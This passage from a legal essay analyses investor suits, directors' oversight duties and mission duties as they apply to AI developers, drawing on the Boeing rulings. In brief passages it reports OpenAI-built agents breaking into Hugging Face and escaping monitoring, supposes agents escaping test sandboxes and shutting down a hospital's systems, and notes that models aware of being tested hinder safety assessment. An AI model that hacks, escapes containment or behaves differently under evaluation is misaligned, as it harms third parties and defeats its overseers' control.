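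To bring a Section 11 claim over this offering, buyers have to sue within one year of when they should have discovered an error and within three years of the offering. Under *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), they also have to trace their shares to the registration statement. This is simple for people who bought directly in the offering. It may be much harder for those who bought on the exchange, because Anthropic planned to let directors, officers and some employees sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, and a buyer may be unable to tell whether their shares came from those sales or from the offering.

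Buyers must also have lost money, and Section 11 measures the loss from a price no higher than the offering price. Fortune reported that the shares stood about 45% above the offering price on December 4, so people who still held them then had no Section 11 damages to claim. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models, announced on November 30, would not by itself change whether the registration statement was misleading, because courts judge the statement by the facts on the day it took effect. The same is true of later changes to Anthropic's safety framework, which the company had revised to version 3.4 by July.

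### When risk warnings protect a company, and when they mislead

A specific warning makes it harder for investors to argue that the company hid a danger. Courts may also dismiss a claim over a failed forecast if the company clearly explained what could go wrong. The 1995 reform gave companies stronger protection for forecasts, but Congress excluded initial public offerings. Anthropic can therefore use it for later forecasts, but not for those in its offering document.

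Warnings do much less to protect a false statement about the present. If a developer writes that it tests whether every model can help with biological weapons, but it doesn't, a warning elsewhere that tests may miss some dangers does not correct the error.

A warning can itself be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court in California let investors sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The same court ruled similarly in 2023 against Facebook, which had warned that people could misuse its users' data when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. An appeals court in Ohio has been more favorable to companies, reasoning in *Bondali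 v. Yum! Brands* (2015) that readers understand warnings to be about the future.

Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where federal judges must follow the stricter California rulings. Its IPO filing did not present all of its risks as hypothetical, since it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example when it warned that autonomous AI can have unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

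It is harder to determine how much detail a developer owes investors when the developer itself is uncertain. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that a September draft of the filing said models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in the public version that the company may discover some capabilities only after release. Such warnings give a developer a good defense if a later model behaves in ways no one expected. They would help much less if the developer's safety board had already seen the dangerous behavior when the company described it as a possibility.

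### How courts have treated safety statements after accidents

Investors rarely win lawsuits over general claims such as "safety is our top priority", which courts tend to treat as puffery. Lawsuits over more specific comparisons are harder to predict. In September 2026, before its offering, Anthropic said it had the "strongest safeguards", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. If a developer made such a claim only in the press, investors would need to sue under Rule 10b-5, and the judge would first have to decide whether the claim was specific enough to check.

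A company's safety assurance can be misleading if its own internal review has found a problem, as Boeing's statements about the 737 MAX show. After the first of the plane's two fatal crashes, in October 2018, Boeing told the public that it was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that an internal review had already concluded that the plane's flight control software posed an ongoing safety issue, and that Boeing had started to redesign the software. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million, both without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

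The SEC had to show only negligence under the rules it relied on, while investors suing Boeing in Chicago under Rule 10b-5 had to allege intent or recklessness. The judge dismissed some of the investors' claims in 2022 and let others proceed.

Investors can also base a claim on published safety figures. Massey Energy reported low injury rates before an explosion at one of its West Virginia mines killed 29 people in 2010. Investors alleged that the company had misrepresented its safety record. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2012, and the case later settled for $265 million. The closest equivalent for an AI developer might be a published count of safety incidents that omitted many of them.

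Even so, investors can find it difficult to sue as a group over what a company said before an accident. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), investors claimed that BP had overstated its safety improvements before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A federal appeals court refused to let those who bought shares before the spill sue as a class, partly because some might have bought them even if they had known the true risk. It allowed a class action by investors who bought after the explosion and claimed that BP had understated how much oil was leaking. An AI developer may similarly face more legal risk from a false account of an incident than from earlier optimistic statements about its safeguards.

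### Exaggerated claims about AI

Recent cases about exaggerated AI claims, often called "AI washing", mostly concern what a product can do, but the same reasoning applies to safety. Presto Automation told investors that its voice system for taking drive-through restaurant orders eliminated the need for human order-takers. The SEC found in 2025 that the vast majority of orders still needed human help.

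A case that year against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, shows the difference between the two kinds of claim. Investors said the company's offering documents falsely stated that it used AI in its logistics. A federal judge in New York let their Section 11 claim proceed but dismissed their Rule 10b-5 claim because they had not adequately alleged intent.

These cases suggest that judges can decide whether a company described its model accurately without understanding how the model works. They can ask whether people were taking the orders, or whether the software was in use at all. Many safety claims are just as easy to check, such as a claim that outside experts tested a model before release. A claim that a model is "aligned" would be much harder to check, because even experts disagree about how to test for alignment.

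### Are these suits worth having?

Critics argue that in these suits investors mostly pay other investors. A settlement comes from the company's money, which belongs to its current shareholders, or from insurers, who then raise the company's premiums. A pension fund that bought shares before the truth came out and still owns them may be paying part of its own compensation, and lawyers take some of the money. The people hurt in the accident get nothing from the settlement. This objection is strongest for Rule 10b-5 suits over ordinary trading, because the company never received the buyers' money. Section 11 works more like a refund, since the company did receive the money investors paid in the offering.

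Critics also complain that lawyers turn every accident into a fraud claim, because almost any disaster lowers the share price and almost every company has said something reassuring about safety. A&O Shearman's *SEC Will No Longer Object To Provisions Requiring Investors To Arbitrate* (2025) points out that large class actions can also push companies to settle regardless of the merits. For an AI developer, the easiest response might be to say less about safety.

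The rules on intent, puffery and loss already exclude many of the weakest claims. Unlike injury law, investor suits can penalize a developer for misrepresenting its testing before anyone has been physically hurt. That seems valuable for AI, because investors fund the next model, and a developer that exaggerates its precautions can raise money more cheaply than an honest competitor. The SEC could also penalize some of these misrepresentations, but it has limited staff and its priorities change with each administration.

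SpaceX has tried to avoid class actions. Until September 2025, the SEC effectively blocked companies from going public if they required investors to take securities claims to private arbitration. SpaceX was the first major company to go public with such a requirement after that changed, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer*. Its bylaws send most shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, and to arbitration if that court has no jurisdiction. A Section 11 claim would normally stay in the Texas court, while a Rule 10b-5 claim would go to arbitration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*. In either place, each shareholder has to bring a separate claim.

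Few people who lost $2,000 would pay lawyers and expert witnesses to prove that xAI had misdescribed its safety tests. Caroline Crenshaw, the only SEC commissioner to vote against the change, objected that arbitration is less transparent and usually costs individual investors more. Supreme Court precedent strongly supports bans on class actions in arbitration, so SpaceX's ban on them in court may be easier to challenge. A 2025 change to Delaware law appears to stop companies incorporated there from forcing these claims into arbitration, so Anthropic, a Delaware corporation, probably could not impose the same requirement.

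## Directors' duty to oversee safety

Investors who sue for securities fraud have to identify a misleading statement. If a developer's directors ignored safety and the company said little about it, a shareholder can instead bring a derivative suit to make the directors repay what their neglect cost the corporation. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. Most such cases are heard by the state's business court, the Court of Chancery, which has no juries.

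These suits rarely succeed. The most useful rulings for AI developers come from two suits over safety at Boeing. The first survived a motion to dismiss because no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, and the second failed after Boeing had created such a committee.

### Why careless directors rarely pay

Delaware judges start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors made a decision in good faith, with adequate information and in what they believed was the company's interest. A judge who applies the rule doesn't ask whether the decision was wise. If directors read a model's test results, discuss them and approve a launch that goes badly, the rule will normally protect them, even if most experts would have waited.

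The rule does not protect a grossly careless decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against Trans Union's directors, who had approved the sale of the railcar leasing company after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. A year later, the Delaware legislature let companies add an exculpation clause to their charters, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies have added one.

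An exculpation clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith. A shareholder who wants directors to pay for a safety disaster therefore has to show bad faith and not just gross negligence. Bad faith here means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties.

### The two forms of the oversight claim

Directors' duty of oversight is also called the Caremark duty, after a health care company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. In *In re Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches them. He also called a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

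The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. The bank's directors won because they had set up a reasonable reporting system, even though it had failed. The court said directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- They utterly fail to set up any system for reporting or controlling risks.
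- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it. This includes seeing a red flag and deliberately ignoring it.

For many years, directors could usually defeat the first kind of claim by pointing to almost any compliance program. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a Texas company, had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had a food safety program and regulators inspected its plants, but no board committee handled food safety, and managers had no schedule for reporting on it to the board. The board's minutes showed no regular discussion of it, and some alarming reports never reached the directors.

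The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor such a central risk. They have wide discretion over how to do it, but cannot leave it entirely to managers.

Officers have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility, as the Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's* (2023). That case concerned the fast-food company's head of human resources and allegations of sexual harassment. In a 2025 case about the drug company Teligent, a Delaware court allowed claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer over compliance with drug safety rules, but dismissed those against the chief financial officer, whose job did not include such compliance, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims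 In Teligent Case*. At an AI developer, the executive who runs safety testing would be more exposed to such claims than the one who runs sales.

### Why the shareholder must first get past the board

An oversight claim belongs to the corporation, so its directors normally decide whether to bring it. A shareholder could ask them to sue, but they would probably refuse, and a judge would usually respect that decision. Most shareholders therefore try to show "demand futility", meaning that asking would have been pointless.

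To do that, the shareholder must allege specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially. Shareholders usually argue that those directors would probably be liable themselves. The judge considers each director and each claim separately. On a twelve-member board, a strong case against five directors is not enough unless a sixth would probably be liable too or depends on someone who would be.

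The shareholder has to do all this before discovery, relying mainly on public documents and on board papers that Delaware law lets shareholders inspect. The judge looks at the board as it stood when the shareholder sued, so directors who joined after the disaster may count as impartial.

A safety committee can protect directors who do not sit on it. Suppose two of seven directors serve on the committee and only those two see a serious warning. A shareholder would have a good claim against them but would struggle to show that four of the seven directors could not judge the claim fairly.

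Bankruptcy removes the need to show demand futility, because the administrator of the bankruptcy plan can bring claims directly for the company, as Teligent's did. A disaster large enough to bankrupt an AI developer could therefore make its directors much easier to sue.

### Boeing in 2021: no committee for aircraft safety

The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both times, new software pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Public pension funds from New York and Colorado sued Boeing's directors and officers after obtaining more than 630,000 pages of company records.

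Judge Morgan Zurn let the main claim against Boeing's directors proceed in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The board had five standing committees before the crashes, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. One former director said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

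Boeing had an internal Safety Review Board, which was its main channel for safety complaints, but mid-level managers ran it and it had no way to report to the directors. Engineers had found that the new software could cause a catastrophe if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, and nothing in the records showed that this finding reached the directors before the first crash.

The directors also did little to investigate after the first 737 MAX crash. They held their first call about it almost a month later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they formally decided to delay their own investigation. They accepted repeated assurances from Muilenburg, then the chief executive, that the plane was safe, although newspapers had already reported the problem with the software. They did not examine the software critically until April, after the second crash, when they spent two and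 a quarter hours of a meeting on the plane.

Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both forms of the claim. They alleged that the directors had no system for monitoring safety, and that they ignored the first crash, a red flag that was visible without such a system. She rejected the argument that regulators' approval of the plane was enough, because a company can comply with safety regulations while its directors pay no attention to safety.

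The evidence of bad faith came partly from the directors' own words. After the second crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality, and recalled that another company where he had served began every board meeting with product safety. Zurn inferred from this that the directors knew what they should have been doing. She drew the same conclusion from false statements that David Calhoun, the lead director, made to newspapers about how quickly the board had responded to the first crash.

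Using Collins's emails this way seems a little unfair, since he was trying to improve the board's oversight. Making the proposal before anyone died would have protected the directors better than keeping it out of writing, which a cautious lawyer might advise.

Zurn let some claims proceed but dismissed those against Boeing's officers, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide whether to sue them. She also dismissed a claim over the board's decision to let Muilenburg retire with about $38.6 million in unvested shares, because the directors could have had legitimate business reasons for avoiding a dispute with him.

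The directors settled before trial, so no court found that they had acted in bad faith. Their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, one of the largest payments ever in a derivative suit. By Boeing's 2020 estimates, the crashes had cost it more than $22 billion, so the payment covered about 1% of the loss.

The settlement also required Boeing's board to have an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, which the directors had set up in August 2019, and required regular reporting to that committee. At least three directors had to have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Boeing also agreed to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

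### Boeing in 2026: many warnings but no red flag

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet, leaving a hole in the side of the cabin. The plane landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. They had not recorded the removal, and nobody had inspected the work.

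Three pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued. They could hardly claim Boeing had no reporting system, so they argued that its directors had ignored "dozens" of red flags. Zurn (2026) dismissed the whole case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August 2026. The Aerospace Safety Committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board had discussed safety at every meeting. The committee also met within a day of the blowout.

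The funds had spent 95 pages of their complaint describing reports to the directors about untrained workers, faulty parts, missing tools and poor records. Zurn held that a report counts as a red flag only if it meets several conditions:

1. It actually reached the directors.
2. It showed that the company was breaking the law or heading for serious harm, so clearly that ignoring it would imply a conscious disregard of duty.
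3. It pointed to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm.

The shareholder must also show that the directors ignored the red flag in bad faith. An honest attempt to fix the problem is normally a defense, even if it fails.

Several reports did not meet the third condition. The directors had heard about debris left inside planes, unapproved parts and poor control of tools, but the funds did not show that any of these problems had contributed to the blowout.

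The most relevant warning did not meet the first condition. Federal regulators had taken action against Boeing over its records of removed parts, a problem close to what went wrong with the door plug. The directors knew that regulators had opened investigations and demanded corrections, but the funds did not show that the directors knew what the investigations and demands were about. Under Zurn's reasoning, the directors' failure to ask was at most careless.

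Another warning concerned workers who wrongly certified production steps as complete. In 2023, managers told the directors that the rate of these errors had been steady since 2021 and that efforts to reduce it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn held that the warning was still not a red flag, because managers had studied the causes, introduced new training and kept reporting on the problem. In her view, the board did not need to step in because managers were already working on the risk.

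### Business risk and breaking the law

Zurn also distinguished business risk from violations of law. Directors have wide discretion over how much business risk to take, because these choices often have no clear right answer and hindsight can easily mislead a judge. But directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, even if it would be profitable.

Zurn treated Boeing's inexperienced workforce and unreliable suppliers as business risks. The funds argued that the directors had also approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They compared the case to one against the directors of Massey Energy, whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to save money. Zurn found nothing similar at Boeing, which had repeatedly delayed its targets when problems appeared.

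This distinction is hard to apply to safety. An untrained worker who slows production is a business risk, but he also makes the company more likely to break a safety rule. The opinion is also not entirely clear about harm without lawbreaking. Zurn's main test covers a company that is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which need not involve a violation. But she also quotes one earlier ruling that the ignored risks must be legal violations, and another in which the court noted that no Delaware case had imposed liability only for failing to monitor business risk. Directors of AI developers have a strong interest in which of these statements later judges follow.

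Boeing shareholders are also suing in federal court in Virginia, in a case related to the blowout, over what the company said about its oversight of safety. Some of their claims had survived a motion to dismiss before Zurn dismissed the funds' case. Zurn held that this did not help the funds, because making a misleading statement about oversight is a different wrong from overseeing in bad faith. An AI developer's directors could likewise defeat an oversight claim and still face an investor claim over the company's safety statements.

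### Does the 2026 ruling reward form over substance?

A skeptic could say that Boeing's directors avoided liability by holding meetings. Regulators who inspected Boeing after the blowout found 97 alleged violations, some of them by its main supplier. Soon after the blowout, Fortune (2024) wrote that the board had allowed the company to put financial engineering ahead of aviation engineering. If a committee can hear for two years that a problem is not improving and still avoid liability because managers have a plan, other boards may learn to ask for plans without making sure that problems are fixed.

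Yim, Cohen and Weiden of the law firm Fried Frank also read the decision as a retreat. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, they contrast it with a 2025 ruling on Regions Bank. The directors in that case did not ignore the bank's illegal practice, but they took a year and a half to end it while the bank looked for ways to replace the revenue. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that this delay could support a finding of bad faith. She also held that a former executive's complaint could be a red flag, and that several weaker warnings could together amount to one.

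In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley defend the 2026 ruling as proper deference to directors who were trying to do their job. Their firm represents Boeing and the directors, so they are hardly neutral, but there is a good argument for their view. Zurn warned that the funds' theory could turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". If every warning that reached a committee could make its members liable, they would have a reason to ask for fewer warnings. That would be especially harmful in AI, where directors depend on staff to report dangers that outsiders cannot see.

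Other rulings limit how far a board can rely on the appearance of oversight. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the audit committee of Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts, met rarely and failed to act on years of warnings about the company's accounts. The Court of Chancery refused to treat the committee's existence as a defense. In January 2026 the same court let shareholders of eXp World, a real estate company, sue over the company's response to reports of sexual assault. Superficial responses to a red flag may not be enough, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*.

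The ruling seems right that reports of a problem should not by themselves prove bad faith. It is less convincing on the false certifications, because the directors had learned that the existing plan was not working. A judge could have let that part of the case continue and asked what the directors did once they knew. That test would still protect a board that changed the plan, set a deadline or slowed production.

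The 2026 ruling may also reflect pressure on Delaware from states trying to attract its companies. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* calls the ruling's timing significant because these states say Delaware is too hard on directors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation. Since 2025, Texas has let public companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3%, that shareholders must own to bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, that could mean owning $30 billion in shares.

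### The suits over AI so far

No Delaware court seems to have issued a final decision on an oversight claim over AI risk as of early December 2026. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported no decision by mid-May, and Law360's *Operational AI Washing* later reported that there was still no final one. But shareholders have begun to sue the boards of large technology companies over AI, mostly outside Delaware and about how the companies obtained training data.

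On June 30, 2026, a Microsoft shareholder sued 14 of the company's directors and officers in federal court in Washington State. The shareholder alleges that they knowingly let Microsoft infringe copyrights to develop AI and misled shareholders about it, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability and insurance. Authors and publishers had already filed several suits against Microsoft. A shareholder had filed a similar suit against Adobe's board in April.

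A shareholder suit against Alphabet's board followed in November, in federal court in California. It alleges that the directors ignored red flags while the company unlawfully trained models on creative works, images and voiceprints (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). The suit cites a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data.

Training data was a sensible place for shareholders to start, because copyright and biometric privacy are covered by binding law, and a shareholder can argue that the directors let the company break it. Shareholders can also use the earlier suits by copyright holders to help show that the directors had some warning. But an accusation is not proof of a violation, and directors may honestly believe that training on copyrighted books is lawful, as the companies have argued in court. A director who relies on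 reasonable legal advice is not knowingly breaking the law, even if a judge later rejects that advice.

A suit over Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, is closer to the safety claims that AI developers could face. Roblox shareholders accuse the company's directors and executives of failing to protect children and of insider trading. The defendants have asked Delaware's chancellor to dismiss the case, arguing that the board consistently monitored safety risks, according to Law360's *Roblox Brass Seek Exit From Insider Trading, Child Safety Suit*. Essentially the same defense worked for Boeing in 2026. If it succeeds here, directors of chatbot companies will be able to cite a case about harm to young users as well as one about aircraft.

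Tian (2026) argues in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* that Nvidia's directors could face oversight suits from shareholders because they defer too much to its chief executive. Deference alone is a weak basis for such a claim. In the first Boeing case, it mattered because the directors kept accepting Muilenburg's assurances after a crash had given them a specific reason to doubt him.

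### Does danger from AI count as a central risk?

The argument for treating AI safety as a central risk starts from *Marchand*. A developer that sells little besides AI models depends on their being safe enough to use, much as Blue Bell depended on its ice cream being safe to eat. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post, makes this argument about AI systems that can repeatedly modify how they improve themselves, with little human review. If a company builds many products on such a system, one failure could spread to all of them. The post says that safety and control could plausibly count as a central risk, but acknowledges that no court has held this.

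The best precedent for directors involves SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers altered one of its updates in 2020 and used it to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders said the directors had neglected cybersecurity, which was obviously important to such a company. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022) because the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or let the company break the law. The court treated how much to spend on keeping criminals out as a business decision.

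Few laws set safety standards for AI models, so directors could argue that the risk of an AI disaster is also a business risk. Accepting this argument would have a strange result, because directors would have the most freedom where the danger was newest and legislators had not yet acted. But Delaware judges can reasonably reply that their expertise is in corporate law and that legislators should decide how safe AI has to be.

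The SolarWinds ruling may not apply as easily when a developer's own agents do the hacking. SolarWinds was a victim of outside criminals, whereas OpenAI built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a shareholder could argue that OpenAI's directors were overseeing the company's own conduct. But to base a claim on the anti-hacking laws, the shareholder would need evidence that the directors knew such break-ins were likely and let the tests continue anyway.

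California's SB 53 makes the shareholder's argument easier because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If staff warn the directors that the company is about to skip a test promised in its framework, they are warning of a violation of law. The directors can more easily call a reported danger a business risk if the framework does not mention it. A vague framework may therefore protect directors as well as the company. Even a clear violation would not prove bad faith, as Stanford Law School points out, because the shareholder must still show what the directors knew and chose to do.

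The Stanford post advises companies' lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a matter of legal compliance. This would probably lead directors to take it more seriously, but it would also increase their liability if they did nothing. Some lawyers might prefer to describe the same danger as a technical challenge.

AI could also change what counts as a warning. The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the legal standard stays the same when companies use AI to detect problems, and that directors cannot consciously ignore an alert they never received. But they may act in bad faith if they learn that the monitoring system is missing problems and do nothing.

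OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face break-in from the victim, so its directors now know that its monitoring can miss a serious escape. If a similar attack went unnoticed in 2027, a shareholder would compare the Hugging Face break-in to the first Boeing crash. The directors could answer that OpenAI has since tightened its security and detected another escape within minutes. Under the 2026 ruling, a real effort like this would probably protect them even if it proved inadequate.

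### How the Boeing rulings apply to AI safety boards

Directors of the leading developers should be fairly safe from the first form of the claim, as long as their committees meet and receive reports. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of directors, as Boeing's does. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a poor substitute for that committee because the trustees are not directors.

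OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group somewhat resembles Boeing's old Safety Review Board, since both consist of managers. OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation. But a shareholder of the operating company would sue that company's own directors, who would want to show that they also received the committee's findings.

The second form of the claim depends more on what the reports contain. Suppose a developer's safety committee learns each quarter that a few AI agents have escaped from test environments without causing harm, and each time managers explain the cause and describe a fix. In the fourth quarter, some agents shut down a hospital's computers, and the developer pays $500 million in compensation. A shareholder would have a record of repeated warnings about exactly this danger. But the directors could respond, as Boeing's directors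 did, that managers were working on the problem, and would probably win.

Now suppose that the head of security had told the committee in the third quarter that the company's SB 53 framework required isolated computers for these tests, and that the company was not using them. Complying would delay the next model by two months. The committee's minutes record that its members discussed the delay, decided the company could not afford it and allowed the tests to continue. The directors had therefore been warned of a violation of law involving the same failure that later caused the harm. Like the Regions Bank directors, they had put revenue ahead of ending the violation. If the committee's members made up at least half of the board, the shareholder would have a good chance of defeating a motion to dismiss.

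## Duties to a stated mission in public benefit corporations and nonprofits

A derivative suit recovers money for the corporation, so it does little for people who think a developer has broken a promise to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a promise to serve humanity into their legal structures. Each operating company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's company, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. These structures give directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit but give outsiders very little power to make them do so.

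### Balancing profit and purpose

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must connect safety spending to the shareholders' long-term interests. They usually can, since accidents are expensive. But in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down a measure that craigslist's founders had adopted to protect the site's community-minded culture. The court held that directors of a for-profit company cannot openly reject the goal of increasing its value to shareholders.

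Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not rank or weight these three considerations.

It also protects directors who try. They satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director's decision self-interested.

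The public benefit corporation statute gives directors a defense if they act cautiously, but it rarely requires them to. Suppose Anthropic paused the release of new models, lost $2 billion in revenue as a result, and was sued by a shareholder. The directors could answer that they thought the public was in danger, without having to show that the pause would eventually pay for itself, and they would very probably win. But if they had read the safety committee's reports and ended the pause early because they were worried about a competitor, a judge would probably accept that decision too.

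Here, a safety board mainly helps show that a decision was informed. Directors who approved a launch without looking at the safety board's findings could lose the statute's protection, though they would seldom have to pay damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, getting the balance wrong does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when the director had no conflict of interest. An exculpation clause would therefore normally cover the error, and the shareholder could hope only for a court order. The separate duty of oversight still applies.

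### Who can sue over the balance

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Anthropic's share sale therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, a small holding for many pension funds. OpenAI is not listed, and 2% of it would be worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

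A safety campaigner could not buy shares after a reckless launch and then sue, because a shareholder who brings a derivative suit must normally have owned shares when the wrong occurred. Most shareholders want a return on their money, so they seem more likely to fault directors for too much caution than for too little.

Members of the public cannot sue to enforce a company's stated mission. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Adam Raine's parents, for example, can bring injury claims against OpenAI but cannot sue its directors for neglecting its mission to benefit humanity.

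At least every two years, the company must give shareholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, its standards for measuring progress and the facts about its progress. It need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require that. A false statement could support an investor's fraud claim, which may be a more practical threat than a suit over how the directors balanced competing interests.

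A company can also give up its public purpose. Delaware used to require a two-thirds shareholder vote for this, but since 2020 an ordinary charter amendment has been enough. xAI, then a Nevada company, dropped its public benefit status in 2024.

### Why attorneys general enforce charitable duties

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe loyalty and care to its purpose, and they must use its assets for that purpose even if they come to prefer another good cause. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a nonprofit that ran a Los Angeles hospital wanted to lease out the building and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. A California appeals court held that it could not stop running a hospital, even though clinics are also charitable.

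The beneficiaries of a charity are usually a large and indefinite group, so hardly anyone has a big enough stake to police it. If every member of the public could sue, charities would spend much of their money on lawyers. American states therefore rely mainly on their attorneys general to enforce charities' duties. California's law covers out-of-state nonprofits that hold assets in California, so both California and Delaware supervise the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit.

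Courts have made a few exceptions to the general rule that only an attorney general can sue to enforce a charity's mission. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the majority of a college's trustees decided to turn it into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court let the minority trustees sue to stop the change, partly because an attorney general may never learn of a problem that insiders can see. By the same reasoning, a dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation might be able to sue, although a judge might apply Delaware law to that question instead of California law.

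### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which a separate company would run the business and the nonprofit would fund work in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that opposed the plan, points out that the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, and OpenAI changed the plan.

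Under the final version, the Foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and special shares that let it alone appoint the company's directors. Either the Foundation or two-thirds of the shareholders can remove directors, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period.

The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) contains the most unusual term, which requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On these issues, the rule replaces the balancing that Delaware's statute would otherwise require.

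This duty is stricter than negligence law in one way. Under the Hand formula, a developer can count its own costs, so the $30 million cost of a four-week delay could justify launching on time. An OpenAI director may not weigh that $30 million on the shareholders' behalf. But the director may consider what users would lose by waiting, and could even argue that the revenue would serve the mission by paying for safety research. A court would have to decide whether that was the director's real reason for launching on time.

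A contract between the company and the Foundation gives the Safety and Security Committee what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, as saying the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. Others told the outlet that the company could still end up in control.

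Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority. They do not know, for example, which decisions count as safety decisions, or whether the company needs the committee's consent before acting or only has to stop if the committee objects.

### Two directors outside the company's board

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. They owe their loyalty to the mission at Foundation meetings, but at company meetings they must balance the mission against shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security. The memorandum requires annual training on the difference. It also required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who, like safety committee chair Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board.

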